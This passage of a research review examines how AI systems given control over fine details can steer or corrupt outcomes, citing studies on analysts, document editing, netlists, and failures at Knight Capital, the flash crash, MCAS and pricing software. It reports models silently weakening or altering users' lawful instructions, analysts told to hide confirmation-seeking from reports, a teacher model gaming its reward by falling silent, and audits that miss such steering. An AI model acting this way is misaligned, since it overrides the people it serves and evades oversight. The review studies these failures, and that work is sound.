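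3. Past records can't tell the two programs apart, because the event has never happened. The second program therefore keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
4. Once the event happens, the AI can follow the second program for the rest of its life at a total cost of about Δ bits.

Δ is small when the event and the goal are both simple. For the purchasing firm, the event might be the first day both suppliers are closed. As records accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes harder to describe, but this difficulty grows extremely slowly.

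Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an old open language model. They trained a copy to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and empty replies got a safe, neutral score. Falling silent used much of its budget, but staying silent then used little more. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original model's better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

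In longer conversations with the same total budget, the teacher had fewer nats per word. Compared with shorter conversations, it still fell silent about as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. A per-action limit on divergence would therefore be misleading, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans' behaviour gives it. If one plausible model rules out paying into a personal account, the AI can't do it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the people. However, nobody yet knows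 a practical way to compute this imitator, and the AI has to ask for help more often early on.

The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run, and a silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. But the experiment shows that a real model can use a small budget to settle into behaviour that its training data would hardly ever contain.

### AI analysts that choose the details

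Data analysis is a good place to measure steering, because the same question and data leave an analyst with dozens of reasonable choices. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts three tasks:

- Do soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin?
- How does AI assistance affect the time programmers take to finish a task?
- Are the policy views of people who watch more TV news more closely aligned with their ideology?

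Each task specified the dataset, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. The AI analysts chose everything else, including how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which other factors to adjust for and which statistical model to use. They then had to state whether the data supported the hypothesis.

Bertran and colleagues used four models, all from 2025, and five styles of instruction. The first was neutral. Two added an opinion, one that the hypothesis was probably false and the other that it was true. The fourth told the analyst to search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth also told the analyst to maximise that evidence by whatever means and not to mention this in its report.

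Another AI audited each run by reading the full transcript, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected runs that contained invented results, targeted the wrong quantity or used unsuitable methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Instruction | Share of runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis true | 22% |
| Seek confirmation | 53% |
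| Seek confirmation by any means | 57% |

The share of analysts who reported support for the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking instructions by 34 percentage points on the TV news task and 66 on the programming task. The audit narrowed these gaps but did not close them, so some of the steering remained after a check that covered far more than a manager's monthly report would.

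Most of the effect came from telling the analysts to seek confirmation. Merely stating an opinion about the hypothesis made a modest difference. The experiment is therefore a better guide to an AI deliberately pursuing another goal than to one with a mild bias. It is still relevant to the strong form of the claim, which is supposed to hold whatever the AI is trying to do.

Specifying the coarse choice in more detail can leave less room to steer. In a separate test on the soccer data, Bertran and colleagues gave the AI analysts one human team's written method and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the human team's result, and the decisions the written method left open did not change its conclusion.

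### When a stated belief is enough

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a stronger effect from opinions alone. They gave AI analysts a short statement of belief on one of four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health or whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They asked every analyst to work rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. Each analyst fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, then chose one to report.

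On immigration, analysts with opposite beliefs tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who studied the same data. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and welfare attitudes.

In the first round, the two sides got nearly identical results. The gap grew as each analyst used earlier results to decide what to try next. For example, two analysts saw almost the same negative estimate. The one with anti-immigration beliefs took it as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. The gap widened again when the analysts chose which model to report. That last choice alone, one model out of 100, amounts to about 6.6 bits.

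The requirement to try 100 models gave every analyst many results to choose from, which may partly explain why beliefs mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Reviewing the final reports did not remove the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and it passed reports from both sides at similar rates. Human experts checked 40 of the reports and passed 31 by majority vote. The reviewers saw a summary of each chosen method, so they could judge whether the method was sound but not whether the analyst had picked it for its result. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate.

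A collection like this makes it possible to measure selection after the fact. Miao and colleagues define a result's *m-value* as the share of acceptable analyses that are at least as extreme, doubled to allow for both directions. A result with an m-value of 0.05 is among the most extreme 5%. If researchers picked acceptable analyses at random, about 5% of their results would fall in that range. In fact, 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration did, as did 40% of the statistically significant ones.

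A low m-value does not prove that someone cherry-picked a result, since an unusual method can also be the best one. The measure also depends on which analyses the AI tries. However, the whole collection cost only about $100, and a second AI system agreed with the first on 93% of judgements about which human results were in the most extreme 5%.

### One choice can decide the answer

Human analysts disagree in much the same way without being told to. When 29 teams studied the soccer data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another project, 73 teams studying immigration and welfare disagreed even on the direction of the effect. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse it independently. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave roughly the same result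 as the original.

The evidence is mixed on whether human analysts steer results towards their own beliefs. Bertran and colleagues cite the soccer and immigration projects as finding little connection between beliefs and results. But Miao and colleagues cite a later study of 42 of the immigration teams, in which researchers' results tended to match their politics.

Some choices also steer the result much more than others. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI analysts the same ten years of stock-market data, with no instruction to favour any answer. When asked whether trading volume had grown, analysts who measured it in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares typically found that it fell 4.6% a year. Choosing between these two measures takes only one bit of selection, and it was enough to reverse the answer. After the analysts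 reviewed each other's reports, 42% changed how they measured something, but the results remained about as spread out as before.

Gao and Xiao then used AI to test whether the conclusions of ten published papers held up under other reasonable methods. In one paper, the conclusion held up in 58% of the analyses that kept the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. The ten papers mostly did not mention the choices that could do the most to overturn their conclusions. To keep control of the result, a manager would need to have those few choices identified and then make them personally.

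### Decisions that a checklist misses

One way to find them is to list every kind of decision in advance and ask the AI to report what it chose. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined how much such a list leaves out in *ForkSCOPE*. They took 204 of Bertran and colleagues' AI analyses of the soccer data and 19 analyses by human teams, used AI to extract the decisions from the code itself, and had people check the results.

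Bertran and colleagues had sorted decisions like these into a fixed scheme of 21 categories, but about a third of the 1,120 decisions they recorded did not fit any of them. Balaji and colleagues also compared their findings with a shorter codebook of 11 decision points. It had no entry for 60% of the decision points that analysts reached most often, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. Such lists miss decisions such as trying out models in code that the analyst never hands over and switching off the software's warnings.

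Balaji and colleagues found 317 points at which analyses diverged, but only 17 were both common and truly contested. Those 17 accounted for about a quarter of the variation in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis in new cases. The most important was how the analyst calculated the margin of error, which can decide whether a result counts as statistically significant.

Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written reports. The purchasing firm could face the same problem. Its list might cover which supplier gets each order but not how the AI records a late delivery. If the AI consistently excuses A's delays and logs B's, the manager's own figures will favour A.

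These numbers are approximate and come from one dataset. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the final grouping step on the same input, the count varied between about 281 and 317, although the common decision points stayed the same. Using a different AI model to read the code roughly doubled the share of unreported decisions. Particular decisions were only shown to correlate with the verdict, because nobody assigned them at random.

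## Errors that build up in delegated editing and coding

When people delegate editing to an AI, each edit starts from the file the last one produced. A wrong price in the purchasing firm's supplier list stays there, and later edits may copy it into an order or a budget. In theory, the total loss can at worst grow with the square of the number of steps. Several experiments from 2026 measured how errors build up in practice.

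### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) reports a test, DELEGATE-52, in which 19 AI models made long series of edits to documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The experiment paired each edit with another that undoes it, so that the correct result after many edits would be the original document. For example, one instruction splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, and the next merges those files back into one, in date order.

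Each model made ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, in what the researchers call a relay. Every edit took place in a new session. The model received the current files and some related documents it didn't need, but no record of earlier sessions.

For each field, a program then split the final document into its parts and compared them with those of the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Listing the ingredients in a different order doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers it a lot.

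These are the scores of the three best models, all from spring 2026 or earlier. The last column shows what would have happened if every round trip had lost the same share of the document as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | Prediction from constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

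Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about half the document.

### Why the decline slows down

The best models lost less than the constant rate predicts, and their losses per round trip shrank as the relay went on. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the tenth. So the averages show no sign of errors causing more errors at an increasing rate.

Repetition explains some of this. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the models did some pairs twice. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat one pair ten times, and its score fell only to 87%, compared with 67% when the edits varied. They suspect the main test would have shown larger losses if every document had had ten different pairs.

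Differences between documents may also matter. Suppose a model handles half of its documents perfectly but loses 12% of the remaining content in each of the others on every round trip. The average score is 94% after one round trip. If every document lost 6% per round trip instead, the average would fall to 54% after ten, but here it falls only to 64% because half the documents are still intact. The average decline can therefore slow down while the vulnerable documents keep losing content at the same rate.

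The damage also kept building up in a longer relay, where GPT-5.4's score fell from 73% after 20 edits to 59% after 100, even though the edits repeated many times.

A model's score after a few edits can be a poor guide to its score after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits, but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Document length also has a larger effect as the number of edits grows. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 90% on documents ten times as long. After 20 edits, the scores were 91% and 60%.

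### A few severe failures

The average scores fall smoothly, but individual relays lose most of their points in large drops. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as critical if one round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points. Such failures caused more than 80% of the damage for every model.

| Model | Relays with a critical failure | Average loss from critical failures | Average loss from smaller errors |
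|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38% | 19.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 26.6 points | 4.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 26.4 points | 6.3 points |

The losses in this table are averages over all relays, including those with no critical failure. In relays with at least one, critical failures caused losses of roughly 50 points in total. The better models had fewer critical failures, and had them later.

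This undermines premise 2, that each choice has small stakes. The stakes of a choice are the most it can change the outcome. Dividing Gemini's total loss by 20 gives an average of about one point per edit, which understates the stakes. If a round trip can lose 30 points, four of them can destroy the document. Multiplying the stakes by the number of edits between checks, as in the firm's $8,300 ceiling, then gives a useful limit only if someone checks after almost every edit.

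It is as if the purchasing AI chose well on 9,990 orders and, on the other ten, bought parts that stopped the production line.

These edits may be too big to count as fine-grained choices. Splitting up a set of accounts means deciding where every entry goes, so a critical failure might consist of many small mistakes with a single cause. The test can't show whether this is the case, because it measures the document only after both edits in a pair. Some evidence suggests that simpler edits are safer. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 scored 94% on edits that needed one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 83% on edits that combined five.

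Even a simple task can have high stakes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case in which Claude, asked to renumber pages, deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

The harm from a failure also depends on whether a good copy exists. If the firm has kept the original file, a failure that someone notices can be undone in the time it takes to restore that file. In DELEGATE-52, later sessions had only the current version, so the model could not look up what an earlier session had lost.

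The damage may become harder to notice as models improve. Missing content accounted for over 70% of the damage in the weakest models but only about a quarter in the two Claude models, where the rest was content that was still there but wrong. A file that has lost half its entries is visibly shorter, while a file with altered figures can look normal.

### Python, tools and verification

Python code was an exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98%, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. No other field had a majority of models at that level, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check their answers and so provide a training signal.

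That is good news for coding agents, but the score measures only whether the content of a program survived, not whether the code becomes harder to maintain as agents keep adding to it. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes and each time writes a new copy of a function instead of reusing the old one. Every change passes its tests, but anyone who later finds a bug in the function has to fix it in every copy.

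Tools did not help in the other fields. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code. On average, the models scored 6 points lower with the tools than without them. GPT-5.2 dropped the least, from 66.1% to 63.4%. The models could have written programs to change one line and leave the rest of a file alone, but they more often wrote out files themselves.

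A better harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, might change this result. *DocOps* (2026), another test of document work, found that an agent's success depends heavily on its harness. The main difficulty was keeping track of the document across many steps, not making any single edit.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft, May 2026), by the DELEGATE-52 researchers, makes a similar point. It says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with specialised tools and verification loops, in which the system checks and corrects its work before moving on. It gives no figures for how much these measures help. It also stresses that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with little human oversight, and does not measure whether users get their tasks done or are happy with the results.

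A verification loop can only catch the errors its checker detects. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched the originals. When the two were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. AI judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

Asking a model to revise its own work can make the work less accurate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy on a question-answering test fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after a second pass. A program that checks every figure against a saved original uses better information than a model rereading its own draft.

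### Repairing a web page from a good or a damaged copy

DELEGATE-52 doesn't show how much of the later damage comes from earlier mistakes. *MT-Web2Code* (Li, Hu and colleagues, August 2026) tested this directly with web pages. Software damaged a good page in five steps, and an AI agent then had to undo the damage one step at a time. The researchers had a copy of the page from before each step, so they knew the correct result for every turn.

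In one condition, the AI model Kimi K2.6 started each turn from its own last output. In the other, it started from a correct copy of the page at that stage. The tasks were about equally hard from turn to turn. Repair quality stayed roughly level when the model started from correct copies, but fell substantially over the five turns when it worked from its own output.

Earlier mistakes therefore caused most of the decline, at least for this one model. Li and colleagues conclude that later turns inherit and amplify those mistakes. But inheritance alone may explain some of the gap. Their score covers the whole page, so an old error keeps lowering the score even if it does not make the next repair harder.

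Another test measured how well 13 models left the rest of a page alone while editing part of it. When asked to fix three small faults per turn, most models kept the rest of the page more than 95% similar to the correct version. When asked to rebuild a whole missing section, no model scored above 66% on this measure. Some of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, rearranged the layout of the whole page.

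The researchers scored the two tasks differently, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But in both tasks, the agents had instructions not to modify anything else. A program that rejects any edit outside the marked area would have enforced that rule.

### Up to fifteen edits in one instruction

Electronic engineers describe circuits in text files called netlists, which list each component and the points it connects. A single wrong connection can make the circuit useless. *NetlistBench* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on instructions containing 3 to 15 edits that depended on one another. A model passed only if the final circuit was exactly right.

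The table shows some of their pass rates from August 2026. The last column extrapolates the 3-edit pass rate to 15 edits, assuming that each edit succeeds independently with the same probability.

| Model | 3 edits | 9 edits | 15 edits | Implied for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 56% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 51% | 34% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 6% | 0% | 2% |
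| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 74% | 50% | 31% | 22% |

Much of the drop comes from multiplying the success rates of individual edits. A model that gets each edit right 93% of the time will get three edits all right about 80% of the time, but fifteen only about a third of the time. Claude did somewhat worse than this calculation implies, and GPT-4.1 and the reasoning version of DeepSeek did better, so there is no consistent sign that each edit becomes less reliable in a longer list.

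On a smaller set of 28 cases with 15 edits, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-Flash's pass rate from zero to 54%, which still left nearly half of the circuits wrong.

In NetlistBench the models received all the edits at once, so nobody could check the circuit partway through. Ma and colleagues recommend splitting long instructions into smaller ones and checking the circuit's structure after each. This would shorten the firm's correction delay. At a 93% success rate, about one edit in fourteen would be bad, and a checker would expect to catch it before the next edit could build on it.

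### Newer models and silent changes

These spring 2026 scores are a poor estimate of what the models of late 2026 would score, because models have improved rapidly. Laban and colleagues note that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5%.

Newer models still change things without telling the user, and not always by accident. In *I Know Better Than You* (December 2026), AlShikh gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as recording payment terms the user had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 30%. The other 13 models averaged 6%.

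When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, about three quarters of the replies were admissions that the model had substituted its own judgement. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this pattern looks more like a consistent preference than random slips.

AlShikh tested single drafts, so the results do not show how such changes build up. If the changes tend to go in the same direction, they will not cancel out. Suppose the purchasing firm's AI softens the penalty for late delivery in every contract it drafts. Each contract still looks reasonable, but after 500 contracts the firm has a weaker claim against all of its suppliers.

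## Trading, flight control and pricing: cases where small automated actions changed the outcome

Traders and aircraft makers gave software authority over small details long before language models could edit files, and investigators have closely documented some of the failures. Knight Capital's order router, the selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash and a flight control system on the Boeing 737 MAX all followed fixed rules. None of them learned from data or pursued goals of their own, so their failures show how much harm small actions can do without bad intent. Some pricing software does learn, and it can raise prices while working exactly as its owner wants.

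### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it received 212 small orders from retail investors. The investors had made the coarse choices of what to buy or sell and how much. A Knight program called SMARS handled the details by splitting each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sending them to the exchanges.

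Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS turned those 212 orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The fault began with a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server, that flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that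 the orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

A limit on the size of each trade would have made little difference, since the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight did require order prices to be within 9.5% of the market price, but this limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, such as these. Even if it had, it would have let through any number of orders at ordinary prices.

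The loss averaged about $115 per trade. But the trades affected one another, because Knight's own buying and selling moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. By the end, it held unwanted shares worth about $3.5 billion in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74.

Knight had a cumulative limit of $2 million on the account that collected these positions, but nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic limit would have stopped trading almost at once. If Knight had then lost about 7% of the position, as it actually did, the mistake would have cost roughly $140,000.

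Staff reacted too slowly to substitute for that limit. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the emails were not set up as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

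Even if the firm had responded perfectly within one minute, about 90,000 trades would have gone through, at a cost of around $10 million. That loss is the firm's correction delay multiplied by the stakes, the same calculation that gave the $8,300 ceiling for the purchasing firm, but with a thousand times as much at risk.

The SEC identified several simpler safeguards that Knight could have used, including having a second technician check the installation and a program compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

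### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash, a person at a mutual fund group made the coarse choice to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted protection against a fall in the shares it owned.

The group let an algorithm decide the size and timing of each sale. The algorithm was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time," according to the official report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

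The algorithm sells nine percent of the previous minute's trading volume, so its sales rise as the market trades more. It sells 900 contracts after a minute in which the market trades 10,000, and 7,200 if volume rises to 80,000. During the crash and recovery, trading volume per minute was almost eight times as high as earlier in the day.

Volume could also be high when willing buyers were scarce. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding large positions. In one 14-second period, according to the official report, they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The algorithm counted all that trading as volume. If each contract it sold had changed hands about eleven times in the next minute, those trades alone would have made it sell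 another.

Between 2:32 p.m. and 2:45 p.m., the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1%. By then, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini regained its losses over about the next 20 minutes.

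The damage also reached shares the algorithm was not selling. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) describes how shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and were back above $39 a minute later.

#### How much the sale caused

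CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, disputed the importance of the sale the day after the official report came out. It said that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of the fund's contracts sold while prices were rising. The second point matches the official figures, which show that 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when prices hit bottom. CME had an interest in defending both its market and its customer, but these are serious objections to the idea that one seller simply pushed prices down.

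Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far a sale of this size should move the market. Their model, fitted to about 400,000 ordinary orders for American shares, predicted a fall of 0.61%, but the market fell 5.12%. However, the model assumes a normal pace of selling. This sale took about 20 minutes, roughly fifteen times as fast as two orders of similar size in earlier months, which took five and six hours. If the temporary effect on prices grows in proportion to speed, the predicted fall would be about 9%, more than the actual fall. On this account, the speed of the algorithm's selling affected the price more than the size of the order did.

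High-frequency traders made the crash worse by selling aggressively as buyers disappeared, but did not cause it, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full list of orders, timed to the millisecond, and found that the official explanation fits the data. The US government had also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader, for placing large orders with no intention of trading. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that those orders caused the crash. They also found that trades were reported with growing delays, which may have led traders to withdraw or may just have resulted from the rush of trading.

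Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen put more emphasis on a breakdown in the link between markets. Traders normally keep the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund tracking the same index by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen explains that this link broke down shortly before the crash, which left E-mini sellers with fewer buyers. The two researchers estimate that the large seller lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading at poor prices. Yueshen calls the seller a victim of the crash and says the true cause remains unknown.

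Most of these accounts are compatible. A large, fast sale can set off a crash in a fragile market without accounting for most of the selling. Nobody can rerun the afternoon without the sale, so the studies cannot establish how likely a crash would otherwise have been.

The fund approved an instruction to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume, which made the pace of the sale depend on what everyone else's software did. A minimum price or a minimum duration would have changed the algorithm's behaviour. Spread over five hours, the sale would have averaged 250 contracts a minute instead of about 3,750. The fund could have added either rule, so part of the fault lay in the coarse choice.

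### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software that moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at an aircraft's tail. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It activated only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up.

Boeing made the coarse choice when it decided that the 737 MAX needed MCAS, an automated system for moving the stabiliser, and pilots still chose where to fly. MCAS controlled when the stabiliser moved and by how much. The pilots had not agreed to this division of decisions, since Boeing left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training.

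Boeing originally limited each MCAS activation to about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. According to the Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds during development and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Its safety assessment did not cover the full effect of that change. According to the passage from the same report in Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), Boeing's engineers considered a single faulty activation lasting three seconds, which moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees. A full activation takes about nine seconds at that rate, so they had assessed about a third of one activation and had not considered several in a row.

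The three seconds came from official guidance on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing also classed a faulty activation as "major", a lower rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings reports that Boeing therefore did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a flight simulator.

#### How repeated inputs passed the limit

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation. Pilots could move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column, but doing so also reset MCAS. If the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees again.

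Repeated activations are no worse than one if the pilots fully undo each before the next begins. But if each activation moves the trim by more than 2 degrees and the pilots undo only 2 degrees each time, the remainder accumulates.

| Activation | Distance from the starting position after MCAS acts | After the pilots correct it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° | 0.5° |
| 2 | 3.0° | 1.0° |
| 3 | 3.5° | 1.5° |
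| 4 | 4.0° | 2.0° |

No activation exceeds the limit, but after the fourth the stabiliser is 4 degrees from where it started. If the pilots undo c degrees after each activation, the distance from the starting position just after the nth activation is 2.5n − c(n − 1). When c is less than 2.5, this distance grows with each activation until the stabiliser reaches its mechanical stop or the pilots can no longer hold the nose up.

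Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. One of the two sensors that measured the nose's angle to the oncoming air was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, relied on that sensor alone and activated more than 20 times. The captain kept moving the stabiliser back, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counter MCAS. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, after a sensor of the same kind gave a false reading.

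The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They stopped MCAS by using a pair of switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Pilots could correct the error this way, but only after working out what was wrong while several other warnings were going off and air traffic controllers kept calling. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the sensor failure that would cause those warnings. The tests had therefore made the time pilots needed to correct the error look shorter than it would be in a real emergency.

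MCAS could have compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed. A limit on the stabiliser's total movement away from the pilots' setting would also have protected against faults that affected both sensors at once. A limit on each individual movement could not distinguish safe movements from dangerous ones, because the same 2.5-degree movement is harmless when the stabiliser starts in a normal position but may be fatal when it has already moved 4 degrees.

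The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the aviation regulator. According to the Indonesian report, the regulator had also left the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. Boeing both enlarged the limit on each activation and judged whether the larger limit was safe, so the limit gave less assurance than it seemed to.

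### Pricing software

A shop that uses pricing software chooses what to sell, sets a goal such as profit, and may set a lowest and highest price. The software picks each price within any such limits. A change of a few cents barely affects any customer, and the shop can reverse it within minutes. But if rival shops' software responds to those changes, prices can settle at a level that no shop would have reached alone.

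#### Simulated learners

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known simulation of this effect in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simple learning programs sold similar products over many rounds, and in each round they set their prices from the same 15 options. Their memory covered only the previous round. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

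Each product cost 1 to make. If both sellers looked only at the current round, they would charge about 1.47. If they acted as a single monopoly, they would charge about 1.92. The researchers measured the outcome as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect monopoly. In the main experiment Δ was about 0.85. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

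The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back over several rounds. A price cut therefore brought a brief gain followed by a loss. The programs' designers had allowed each of these prices, and the harm to customers came from the pattern of responses.

These learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, far more than most shops could run. The result also depends on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes later found that similar programs reached prices close to the competitive level if, after each round, they also calculated what other prices would have earned. Calvano and colleagues showed that high prices could emerge without an agreement, but not how often this happens in real markets.

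#### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to the authorities, which makes their prices unusually easy to study. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu used these records to look for the effects of pricing software that became widely available there in 2017.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it, which depends less on local conditions.

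In the 2020 version of the paper, adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its selling price and its wholesale cost, by about 9% on average. Margins did not increase at stations with no nearby competitor. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it.

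Better demand prediction alone would not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help stations with no competitor. The pattern is consistent with the programs having learned not to undercut each other. However, the study had data on prices but not the software's code, so it measured an effect on margins without showing how the software produced it.

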